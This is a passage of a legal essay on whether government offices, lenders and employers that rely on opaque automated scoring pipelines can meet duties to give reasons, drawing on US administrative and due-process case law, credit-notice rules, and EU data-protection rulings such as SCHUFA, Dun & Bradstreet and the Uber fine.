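*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, examines the argument in the context of agencies issuing general rules. It calls facts about a model's design, training and testing second-order information. An agency that supplies enough of this information can probably satisfy arbitrariness review, at least formally. Supporters of this view rely on courts' deference to agencies on difficult technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), for instance, the Supreme Court deferred to a nuclear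 regulator's assumptions about leaks from waste in long-term storage.

The note questions whether this deference should extend automatically to machine learning. The nuclear regulator was working in its own field on a question that nobody could answer with certainty. An agency that knows about drugs or disability does not necessarily know how to design a model. Some questions that agencies give to models, such as the date of a claimant's last medical appointment, have definite answers that a person could find in the file.

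Overall accuracy can also be high when the error rate among refusals is high. Suppose the caseworkers refused 1,000 of the 10,000 test claims and the pipeline refused 1,100. If the two disagreed on 500 claims, they agreed on 95%, but the pipeline must have refused 300 claims that the caseworkers granted and granted 200 that they refused. So 300 of the pipeline's 1,100 refusals, or 27%, went against the caseworkers' judgment. A refused claimant would want to know that figure. Even a much better figure would be a fact about the pipeline, and the claimant could not answer it with a document about their own tenancy.

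A model may also breach *State Farm*'s bar on improper factors. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical statute that requires an agency to consider three factors. The agency trains a model on data about all three, but the model may put 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or infer a fourth that the statute excludes. An investigator can test for a factor's influence by rerunning the pipeline with one fact changed, so Salem goes too far in concluding that an agency cannot know exactly what its model considered. But such tests cover only the factors that somebody thinks to try. If the scheme does not let the office count house moves against a claimant, and the moves pushed the score over the threshold, the refusal rests on an improper factor even if the pipeline performs well on average.

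The office would have a better argument if it had adopted the pipeline openly by regulation. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security agency use a published table to decide whether suitable jobs existed for disability claimants, based on their physical capacity, age, education and work experience. The agency did not have to prove in every case that jobs existed, because it had settled that general question by rule. A risk score is harder to contest than this table. Disability claimants could see which row the agency had put them in, dispute the facts that placed them there, and argue that the table did not fit their circumstances. The housing claimant could not do any of this with 4,096 numbers.

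A regulation would also allow challenges to the pipeline as a whole. *Machine Rulemaking* argues that review at adoption is too early, because a reasonably designed model can still go wrong later. Its example is a disability model that starts to delay only claimants named Daniel. The note suggests annual reports on error rates and anomalous outputs, and a right to challenge an agency's continued use of a model. These reports could reveal a pattern affecting thousands of people, but a claimant whose case fits no visible pattern would learn little from them.

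### Explaining on remand

When a court finds an agency's explanation inadequate, it usually remands the case, that is, returns it to the agency. The agency may hope to supply on remand the reason it left out.

*Camp v. Pitts* seems to allow this. The appeals court had ordered a fresh trial on whether the bank should get its charter. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that review should focus on the existing record. If an agency's failure to explain prevents effective review, the judge can obtain further explanation from its officials by affidavit or testimony. That works when an official had a reason and expressed it badly, but nobody at the housing office could truthfully swear to more than the score and the threshold.

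The Supreme Court made this distinction clearer in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a case about the attempt to end a program protecting undocumented immigrants who had come to the country as children. After a remand, an agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not add new ones to the old decision. To rely on new reasons, it must make a new decision and meet the requirements for one. The housing office has no original reason to elaborate on, so it has to decide the claim again.

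An agency that recorded no reason for its action cannot fix the omission by attaching a reason to its court papers. In *Tabor v. Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries* (D.C. Cir. 1977), a board issued rules without the explanation the law requires, then appended a "statement of reasons" to its motion to dismiss the lawsuit. The court refused to uphold the rules on that basis.

A new decision could help the claimant a good deal, because a caseworker would have to read the file and cite a rule of the scheme. If the caseworker raised the house moves, the claimant could send in the landlord's letter about the sale of the building. But a remand does not grant the benefit, and the claim may stay undecided while the rent falls due. Courts also sometimes remand without canceling the original decision, particularly when they think the agency can easily fix its explanation.

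The result may also be the same after a remand, as the managers in *Chenery* found in 1947. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, who studied federal appeals in 1990, found that challengers obtained major changes after roughly 40% of remands. Those cases mostly involved agencies that had already considered the question. An office that had never considered the claim might change its mind more often, or it might look for a ground to support its original result.

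### Whether the rule is too strict

The rule may seem wasteful if the agency can often reach the same result on remand. *Chenery Unmasked* (2012), an article in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, argues that the Supreme Court made a categorical rule where a flexible one would do. It argues that late explanations are sometimes sensible, and that courts have responded by quietly evading the ban on them. On this account, judges created the rule to encourage agencies to act responsibly and to save judicial effort, and they are free to relax it. The article quotes Judge Patricia Wald, who would have eased this ban before any other part of reasoned decision-making. She had in mind cases where the new explanation would succeed and everybody knows that the agency would adopt it.

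*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, in the Yale Law Journal, argues instead that the rule has a constitutional basis and reflects more than distrust of agency lawyers. The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999) reports a less abstract defense by the law professor Ronald Levin. He argued that Congress gives a choice to an agency because of its expertise, so a court that invents a justification is making the agency's choice for it. He added that the public can hold agency heads to account only for choices they made, and that an agency wants to win once it has acted, so its later reasons may not reflect a balanced judgment.

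Levin would still relax the rule a little. Courts could accept a wider range of reasons so long as the agency had properly deliberated on them, since its heads do not consciously settle every point. They could also let counsel show that an argument, though never clearly written down, had been part of the agency's thinking all along. Both changes are reasonable for an office where people discussed a claim but kept poor notes, but they would not help if nobody thought about the claim. Wald's case does not fit that situation either, unless the file contains a fact so decisive that refusal was a foregone conclusion, and the exception for decisions that the law dictates already covers many such cases.

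An agency could instead change its software so that a ground exists at the time of the decision. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping considers chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Ping sets three conditions for using such a model under the Administrative Procedure Act. The model must use the evidence accurately and with no more bias than a person. Its explanations must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result. They must also match the process that produced the decision, because *Chenery* excludes justifications made up afterwards. Ping thinks the method is promising but not ready, partly because officials tend to trust plausible explanations. The housing pipeline writes no steps, so it has no explanations to assess. Having model A write steps would not be enough if model B still worked from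 the vector alone.

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, recommend that courts look more closely where Congress left the agency broad value judgments, where AI does substantive analysis, or where rights or safety are at stake. They would worry less about software that summarizes documents or retrieves facts that officials can check. Some current federal uses are close to this second kind. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule. The housing pipeline would call for closer review because it settles individual claims to a home. But closer review would give the judge nothing more to examine unless the office had to produce something besides the score.

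### The duty to give reasons in Europe

Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons for them. The Court of Justice asks whether the reasoning is clear enough for the person affected to know why the institution acted and for a court to review the decision. In *Michel v. Parliament* (1981), it held that an institution must normally give its reasons together with the decision, and that explaining them after the person has gone to court does not cure the omission.

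The EU rule resembles *Chenery*, but missing reasons are a defect in their own right, which EU judges can raise even if the claimant does not. They consider separately whether the reasons are correct. How much an institution must write depends on the context, and it need not discuss every fact. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU bodies, while national authorities owe a similar duty under general principles of EU law when they apply EU law. A purely national housing scheme falls under national law.

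*Reasoned A(I)dministration*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, considers how this duty applies when EU bodies rely on AI. It concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear. The Court of Justice has since addressed one of them in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that screens airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court warned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. It ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. The concern about remedies applies fully to the housing pipeline, though the ruling itself may not, because the pipeline's models can stay fixed after training.

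National courts have been more specific about what an authority must disclose. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature reserves. Officials used its results in granting permits, and environmental groups objected. The Council reasoned that people who cannot see the choices, data and assumptions in such software are at an unfair disadvantage against the government. It required the responsible ministers to publish this information fully, in good time and without being asked, so that opponents could contest the results and judges could review them.

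AERIUS contains a model of how nitrogen spreads, and an expert can dispute its assumptions about emissions or wind. The housing office could publish its training data, threshold and test results, and a claimant's expert might find a flaw in any of them. It could not publish an assumption about frequent movers, because nobody made one. Disclosure in the Dutch form would therefore be more useful for challenging the pipeline in general than for answering a particular refusal.

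The Italian Council of State went further in judgment 2270 of April 2019. Teachers had objected to software that assigned them to schools, sometimes far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got posts they had asked for. The Council treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The rule therefore had to be knowable, including who wrote it, how it reached decisions and what priorities it applied. The authority also had to be able to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. The Council held the procedure defective solely because nobody could explain how the software had assigned the posts.

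Judgment 8472 of December 2019 added that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject an automated result, and that the authority must guard against discriminatory effects. It also rejected vendors' pleas of commercial secrecy, holding that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

The housing office could satisfy the requirement of human control by giving a caseworker authority to overrule stage C. Translating the formula into a legal rule would be much harder. Stage C translates easily, as "refuse every claim that scores above 0.65", but models A and B are not based on any legal rule that the vendor could write down. Under the Italian approach, an authority would have to replace those models or confine them to work that does not decide claims, such as choosing which files a caseworker reads first.

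## Due process when the person cannot learn what to answer

Under due process, judges check whether the person affected had a fair chance to answer, whereas in reviewing an agency's ground they check its reasoning. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal and state governments to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The guarantee binds only government, so the housing claimant can invoke it, but a job applicant whom a private employer rejects using the same pipeline can't.

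A benefit counts as property only if a statute or regulation gives the person a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. A scheme probably creates such a claim if it requires the office to pay everyone who meets its conditions, and probably doesn't if the office can choose whom to help. The Supreme Court has never held that new applicants, as opposed to people already receiving a benefit, have such a claim, though several appeals courts have. Suppose the housing claimant has one.

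The leading case on benefits is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City residents objected that officials could stop their welfare payments before hearing from them. The Supreme Court held that a hearing must come first. Officials must give notice detailing their reasons, and the recipient may question adverse witnesses and present evidence in person. The decision-maker should state the reason for the decision and the evidence they relied on, but need not write a full opinion.

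The housing office's letter gives no reasons, and the person would have trouble learning them by questioning witnesses at a hearing, because nobody at the office knows what raised the score.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court was more flexible about timing. The Social Security agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments before he could have an oral hearing. The Court upheld this procedure and set out three factors for deciding how much process is due, which Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* summarizes as the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedures together with the probable value of other safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Eldridge, however, already knew what to answer, because he had received a letter with the reasons for the proposed decision and an invitation to send more evidence.

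### Weighing the housing refusal

The private interest in housing assistance is strong. *Mathews* treated disability payments as less urgent than welfare because they do not depend on financial need. Housing assistance usually does, and a family that can't pay the rent may lose its home before an appeal ends.

The missing reason matters most when a court weighs the risk of error and the value of safeguards. In the vendor's test, 300 of the pipeline's 1,100 refusals went against the caseworkers' judgment. A hearing ordinarily catches mistakes like these, but only if the claimant brings the right evidence. Without a stated reason, this claimant would probably bring payslips and the tenancy agreement, but not the landlord's letter about the sale of the building.

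*Mathews* also covers substitute safeguards, which matters because the office has no stated reason that it could disclose. Ordering it to add an explanation to the letter would be pointless unless someone first worked out the reason for the decision. The realistic substitute is to have a caseworker read the file.

The lack of a stated reason also affects the government's interest, because producing a reason takes more work than disclosing an existing one. If a caseworker needs 45 minutes for each file, reading the 1,100 refused claims would take 825 hours, compared with 7,500 hours for all 10,000 claims. The pipeline would still save the office most of the work of reviewing claims.

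On these figures, the balance favors the claimant. If only 10 of the 1,100 refusals were wrong, a court might decide that reading every file was not worth the cost, even though those 10 people would be just as unable to answer. This is a weakness of the test, which Mashaw criticized in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for emphasizing questions of technique over questions of value. If respect for the person is one of the values behind due process, an accurate system that gives no reasons could still violate due process.

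### Five disputes over automated decisions

Courts do not always weigh these factors when the defect is in the notice itself. In the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their budgets for care at home. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and Idaho's software calculated each budget by starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for age and added $8,881.87 for living situation. Before July 2011, the starting sum had been $54,965.65.

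The notices gave the new total without explaining why it had fallen. The Ninth Circuit applied a settled rule that an agency must give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". It held that the plaintiffs were likely to win and upheld a preliminary injunction, an order that protects people while a case continues. The trial court rejected a fuller notice that Idaho had proposed, with the calculation and the needs assessment attached, because it still did not explain why a person's budget had changed.

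When the case went back, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho (2016) examined the software. Idaho had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 of them to build it. State officials estimated that it set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants. While staff still reconsidered budgets on request, they had raised 62% of those they reviewed. The court applied the *Mathews* factors and found that the state had to let participants use the assessors' scoring booklet at hearings and define "health and safety", the standard used to decide appeals. It also ordered the state to make plans for finding each participant a competent representative and for testing the software regularly.

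In Idaho, the state had reasons for the cuts but withheld them. Officials called them "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs. Once the formula was public, anyone could see how much each answer had added or subtracted.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a private company, SAS, scored teachers by comparing their students' progress on tests with the state average. The district used low scores as a reason for dismissal. SAS kept its software secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and an expert with much greater access could not reproduce them either. Correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which cost money and could change every other teacher's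 score.

The teachers' central complaint was that nobody outside the company could verify the scores (Education Week, 2017). Judge Stephen Smith held that the district could not win the procedural due process claim without a trial. He rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use, reasoning that the Constitution allows governments "blunt tools". The parties later settled.

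The Houston teachers knew that the official ground was insufficient student growth, but not the calculation behind it, which existed in SAS's equations. Even with full disclosure, a teacher would have learned only that students had gained less than the model predicted, not what, if anything, was wrong with the teaching.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a report from COMPAS, commercial software that rated him a high risk for reoffending using a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score as long as it did not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings, including that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies raise the question of whether the scores overstate the risk for minority defendants. Loomis could check the answers and criminal history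 that went into the report, and the sentencing judge had given other reasons. The company was therefore withholding an explanation of only one factor, and Loomis could still contest the judge's stated grounds.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. According to the complaint in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS made these findings without human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in March would appear to have earned $100 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those on benefits.

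MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, why the person had believed that benefits were due, with "I needed the money" as one of the possible answers. The questionnaire did not mention the suspicious earnings. Anyone who failed to reply within ten days received a finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the benefits. The complaint alleged that Michigan's Auditor General had reviewed more than 22,000 findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. The court assumed that figure was true because the case had not yet reached the evidence stage.

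Michigan also had a reason and withheld it. In a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as deciding by logic trees, which are chains of explicit conditions. The agency could have written "your employer reported $1,300 for this quarter", and many people could have answered that they earned it all in March.

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed against agency officials, who had argued that the software, not they, caused the losses. The court replied that "MiDAS did not create itself". The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages from the state for due process violations of this kind. Grant Bauserman had protested a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before admitting that he had done nothing wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can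 Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of workers who could sue at about 40,000. The state announced a settlement in October 2022.

The Arkansas home-care algorithm, which found that an amputee had no "foot problems", also made decisions for which someone could state a reason. According to The Regulatory Review, it harmed nearly half of recipients. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary ban on the system because the state had probably failed to notify the public properly before adopting it. The ruling did not settle what the state must tell an individual patient.

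### From withheld reasons to absent ones

In all five disputes, somebody had written down a formula or rule with recognizable inputs, and a court could in principle order its disclosure. In the housing case, the same order would produce two models and a list of 4,096 numbers. Whether the holdings still apply depends on what the governments in those five disputes did wrong.

One view is that decisions made without a stated reason leave people unable to answer. The rule in *K.W.* depends on what the affected person can do with the notice, and someone who receives no reason is equally unable to answer whether the office withheld one or never had one. The rejection of Idaho's fuller notice supports this view, because if attaching a readable calculation was not enough, attaching a vector can't be enough either.

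*Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), the precedent on which Judge Smith relied, also supports it. Two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine, and the samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted to have them tested independently. The Fifth Circuit overturned the dismissals. The controllers had a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but neither let them check their own results. The agency was not excused by its inability to hand over the samples.

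Otherwise, the housing office would benefit from buying a system that never produces reasons, while Idaho lost for concealing the reasons it had. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit warned against letting new technology give officials "a roadmap for evasion".

*Banks* is an imperfect match, though. The controllers knew they were accused of cocaine use and lacked only the means to test the accusation. The housing claimant is in nearly the reverse position if the vendor opens its models and the office has kept the file. Judge Smith defined an accurate score as one that sound software calculates correctly from the right data. The claimant could rerun the pipeline, get 0.71 again, confirm that the score is accurate in that sense, and still know nothing about the house moves. So the Houston ruling may give the claimant a right to test the pipeline but not a right to a reason.

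The opposing view is that general notice and a fresh hearing are enough. The best support is the Sixth Circuit's second decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023). By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none had lost current payments. Each had received notices identifying the benefit period, the employer, the fraud finding and the statute, with 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal. The agency took money only months or years later. The court held that no earlier case clearly made this procedure unlawful, so the two remaining officials were immune from the suit. It added that the result would have been the same if staff had done the work without software.

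On this argument, a housing claimant doesn't need to rebut the pipeline's output. If an official decides the claim afresh and gives the score no weight, only the scheme's conditions matter. The office could list them and invite evidence on each without explaining the first refusal. Someone who proves that they meet the conditions on income, residence and household size then receives the benefit, whatever the 4,096 numbers contained.

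The 2023 decision is weaker support than it appears, because the court expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution, and it relied on notices that described the accusation. A dissenting judge would have let a jury decide, reasoning that the loss occurred when the agency issued its finding. The housing letter describes no accusation, and the refusal takes effect at once.

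A fresh hearing must also be able to change the result. In Idaho, hearing officers could send a budget back for recalculation but could not raise it. Appeals were also hard to bring. A service coordinator who helped with them testified that preparation took many hours and the hearing itself usually took two to four more. According to the 2019 *Cahoo* complaint, most people learned of the fraud finding only after the time to appeal had passed. A fresh hearing also does little for people who give up because they can't tell whether they have a case.

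The better view is that the notice cases do extend to absent reasons, but that they require less than an account of what moved the score. Before a hearing, the office must identify the fact and the rule on which it will defend the refusal, so that the claimant can prepare. It need not discover that the house moves were the cause, provided that the score plays no part in the new decision. If a caseworker reads the file and finds a ground for refusal there, notice of that ground would satisfy *K.W.*

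If the hearing officer does rely on the score, the claimant needs a way to challenge it. The housing office might cite *Loomis* and call the score one factor among several. Houston's school district made a similar argument, and Judge Smith did not believe it, because the district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whom the scores marked as ineffective. Since stage C refuses every claim over its threshold, the office would have to show that its hearing officers regularly depart from the score.

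The remedy also differs depending on whether a reason was withheld or never existed. Idaho could publish its formula and rewrite its notices, but the housing office has no equivalent to publish. Judge Smith thought that when secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, a court should overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. That remedy works equally well when there is no secret. After the Houston settlement, the American Federation of Teachers reported that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard, which in practice ended dismissals based on the scores.

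## Laws that oblige lenders, employers and platforms to explain

Due process binds only government, so a private company that refuses someone a loan or a job owes an explanation only if a statute requires one. Some statutes do, and they specify what the explanation must contain more precisely than the constitutional rules do. American federal law mainly covers credit and reports that one company compiles about a person and another uses. It would be little help to the housing claimant, because the office lends no money and works from the claimant's own papers. European data protection law covers both public offices and companies.

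To see how the American rules work, suppose the vendor also sells the pipeline to a lender, which refuses the same person a loan because of the same 0.71 score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal ban on discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and give the principal reasons (12 CFR 1002.9). A lender may not merely write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score", so neither "criteria not met" nor a letter reporting only the 0.71 score is sufficient.

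The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, though a list of more than four is unlikely to help anyone. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A lender that knew about the house moves could therefore comply in three or four words, which would be enough to prompt the applicant to send the landlord's letter.

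The commentary also describes a way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then lists the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 28 points for income and 22 for length of residence, and the applicant got 25 and 7, the shortfalls are 3 and 15, so the lender lists length of residence first.

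Model B awards no points for income or residence. Applying the method to its inputs would produce a list of positions in a vector. But the commentary allows other methods, so the lender could rerun the pipeline with altered facts and list the facts whose changes affected the score most.

Whether that is lawful depends on what counts as a factor the lender "actually scored". If the factors are the 4,096 numbers, no letter can be both accurate and specific, so the lender can't use the pipeline to refuse credit. If they are the facts in the file, a letter can comply provided the lender's tests found the right facts. The second reading suits the statute better, because applicants must be able to act on the notice. But under that reading, if the tests missed the house moves, the letter breaches the regulation even if the refusal was defensible.

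Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender can't omit a reason because its model is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the regulation's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. Ticking a box is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal one, so a lender may not pick the nearest entry when none is accurate.

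The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal has limited effect because a circular only interprets the law. Regulation B itself rejects "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason, and it has no exemption for models that are hard to interpret. But applicants no longer have a federal regulator publicly committed to that reading. A lender that gives a stock reason still takes a greater risk than the housing office does, because an inaccurate reason is itself a violation of Regulation B.

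The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a duty when a lender relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau file. If the lender used a credit score in refusing credit, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The lender may list a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries was a key factor. These factors explain the score and not the refusal, so the lender may also have to list its reasons for the refusal. Bureaus commonly send the factors to the lender as short codes along with the score. The Act does not require these disclosures for a score that the lender calculates only from the applicant's own documents.

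### Job applicants and the Eightfold case

No general federal statute requires an American employer to tell rejected applicants why it rejected them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice rules do apply to employers that act on consumer reports, and a pending lawsuit tests whether an automated assessment of a job applicant counts as one.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two applicants in California, filed *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* in a state court in January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court. Eightfold sells a hiring platform to large companies. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the platform predicts whether an applicant will suit a job and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person looks at the application. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled their data without the disclosures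 and consent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) that this theory does not require proof that the platform was biased.

Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyzes information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its reply brief of July 9, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). A search found no later filing or ruling on the motion. The CFPB had taken a view close to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular on algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew that circular on the same day as the two circulars on credit.

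The vendor in the housing example would have the same defense, and it might be stronger there because model A uses only what the applicant submits. If courts nevertheless accept the plaintiffs' theory, vendors might have to follow procedures to ensure accuracy and reinvestigate disputed information, according to ZwillGen, another law firm. Employers might have to obtain authorization and give notice before and after a rejection.

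Even then, applicants would not necessarily get a reason. The duty to list key factors covers scores that predict credit behavior, not scores that predict how well someone suits a job. A rejected applicant would receive a copy of the report and could dispute an error in it, such as a job that the software had attributed to the wrong person, but a report containing only the score 0.71 would have nothing to correct.

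States are filling part of this gap. In 2025, California's privacy agency finalized rules on automated decision-making technology, with duties that begin on January 1, 2027. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists hiring, firing and pay among the decisions they cover. On request, a business must explain the technology's logic well enough for people to understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them. A list of vector components would not meet that standard. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They bind businesses above a certain size but not public offices, so the job applicant would have a right that the housing claimant lacks.

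Other states require less. Colorado repealed its broad AI statute in May 2026 and replaced it with narrower notice and disclosure duties, which also start in January 2027. From October 2027, Connecticut will require some employers to tell applicants which categories of personal data a tool analyzes and how it will assess them. An employer could send every applicant the same general paragraph about the pipeline and never find out why it rejected any of them.

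### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers automated decisions across industries. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorizes it, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorizes automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

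In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that these rules can apply to a company that supplies a score but does not itself refuse anyone. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then turned her down. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and argued that the decision was the lender's. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe the person no information, because it had not made the decision, and the lender would usually not have the information.

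SCHUFA's score and the lender's refusal form a two-stage pipeline, and the court treated the first stage, the scoring, as the automated decision. In the housing example, stage C acts only on the score from model B. By the same reasoning, a separate company running model B would be making automated decisions about claimants it had never dealt with.

The CJEU's next judgment on credit scores, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what a scoring company has to disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling the case saw that this could not be the assessment that had led to the refusal.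 Its expert proposed that the company hand over the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of other scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

The Court of Justice held that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used, and the company must provide it however complex the system is. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept information about how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

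It also limited the trade secrecy defense. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret.

For the housing pipeline, handing over two models and a vector would fail for the same reason as handing over a formula. The Court linked the right to understanding the reasons for a decision before contesting it. "Model A read your whole file" would only identify the data used, and the claimant already knows what was in the file. The Court's suggestion about changes in the data is more promising. The office could tell the claimant that fewer house moves would have brought the score under the threshold, even if no stage of the pipeline put that into words when it refused the claim. The judgment therefore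 seems to require only that the operator can find out afterwards what drove the outcome, not that a reason existed at the time.

The word "actually" is important in the judgment. If the office had another model write a paragraph about missing payslips, and the payslips made no difference to the score, the office would be in the same position as Dun & Bradstreet, which gave CK an account that did not match its own assessment.

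The Dutch data protection authority is less confident that testing can supply an adequate explanation. Under its draft guidance, published in April 2026 and described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a personal explanation should cover the data used as factors, their weights, the intermediate steps, and how these led to the outcome. The authority doubts that any existing technique can do this sufficiently for opaque models, whose many inputs interact in ways nobody can reconstruct. An organization must determine whether it can explain such a model before using it for automated decisions. A language model's explanation of its own answer does not count either, because it can justify the answer without revealing how the model produced it. For example, a model may answer that the square root of 9 is 3 and add that 3 times 3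 is 9.

If the Dutch authority is right, the pipeline can't lawfully make fully automated decisions in the Netherlands. The Court of Justice's judgment is binding and the draft is not, but the two conflict less than they seem to. CK's assessment seems to have used a few named factors, such as date of birth, address and sex, which are easy to vary one at a time. The Dutch draft mentions a Finnish man who asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got a loan if he had been a woman or had Swedish as his mother tongue. A file of payslips and letters can be changed in far more ways, and the office would have to think of the number of house moves as a possible factor before it could test it. The Court's suggestion is probably enough for pipelines whose operators can show that they searched thoroughly, and the Dutch objection is strongest against operators who tried only three or four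 obvious changes.

### The Uber fine and the missing human

Having a reason does not satisfy Article 22 if a machine makes the decision alone. On August 21, 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The CNIL, the French regulator, had received the original complaint from a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) summarizes the findings. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because no person intervened at any point, and drivers with blocked accounts could not earn.

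PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) adds that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and that the authority also found Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. Uber has appealed, which could reduce or annul the fine.

Uber could give a reason that any driver would understand: a low rating. The housing office can't, yet both would breach Article 22 in the same way unless an exception applied. The office could avoid the breach by adding a caseworker, but this would not by itself produce a reason. A 2025 draft from the Dutch authority requires the person to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when appropriate. A caseworker can hardly do that from a score of 0.71 alone, but could do it after reading the file.

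EU Directive 2024/2831 on platform work requires that a person take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and that the platform provide written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026.

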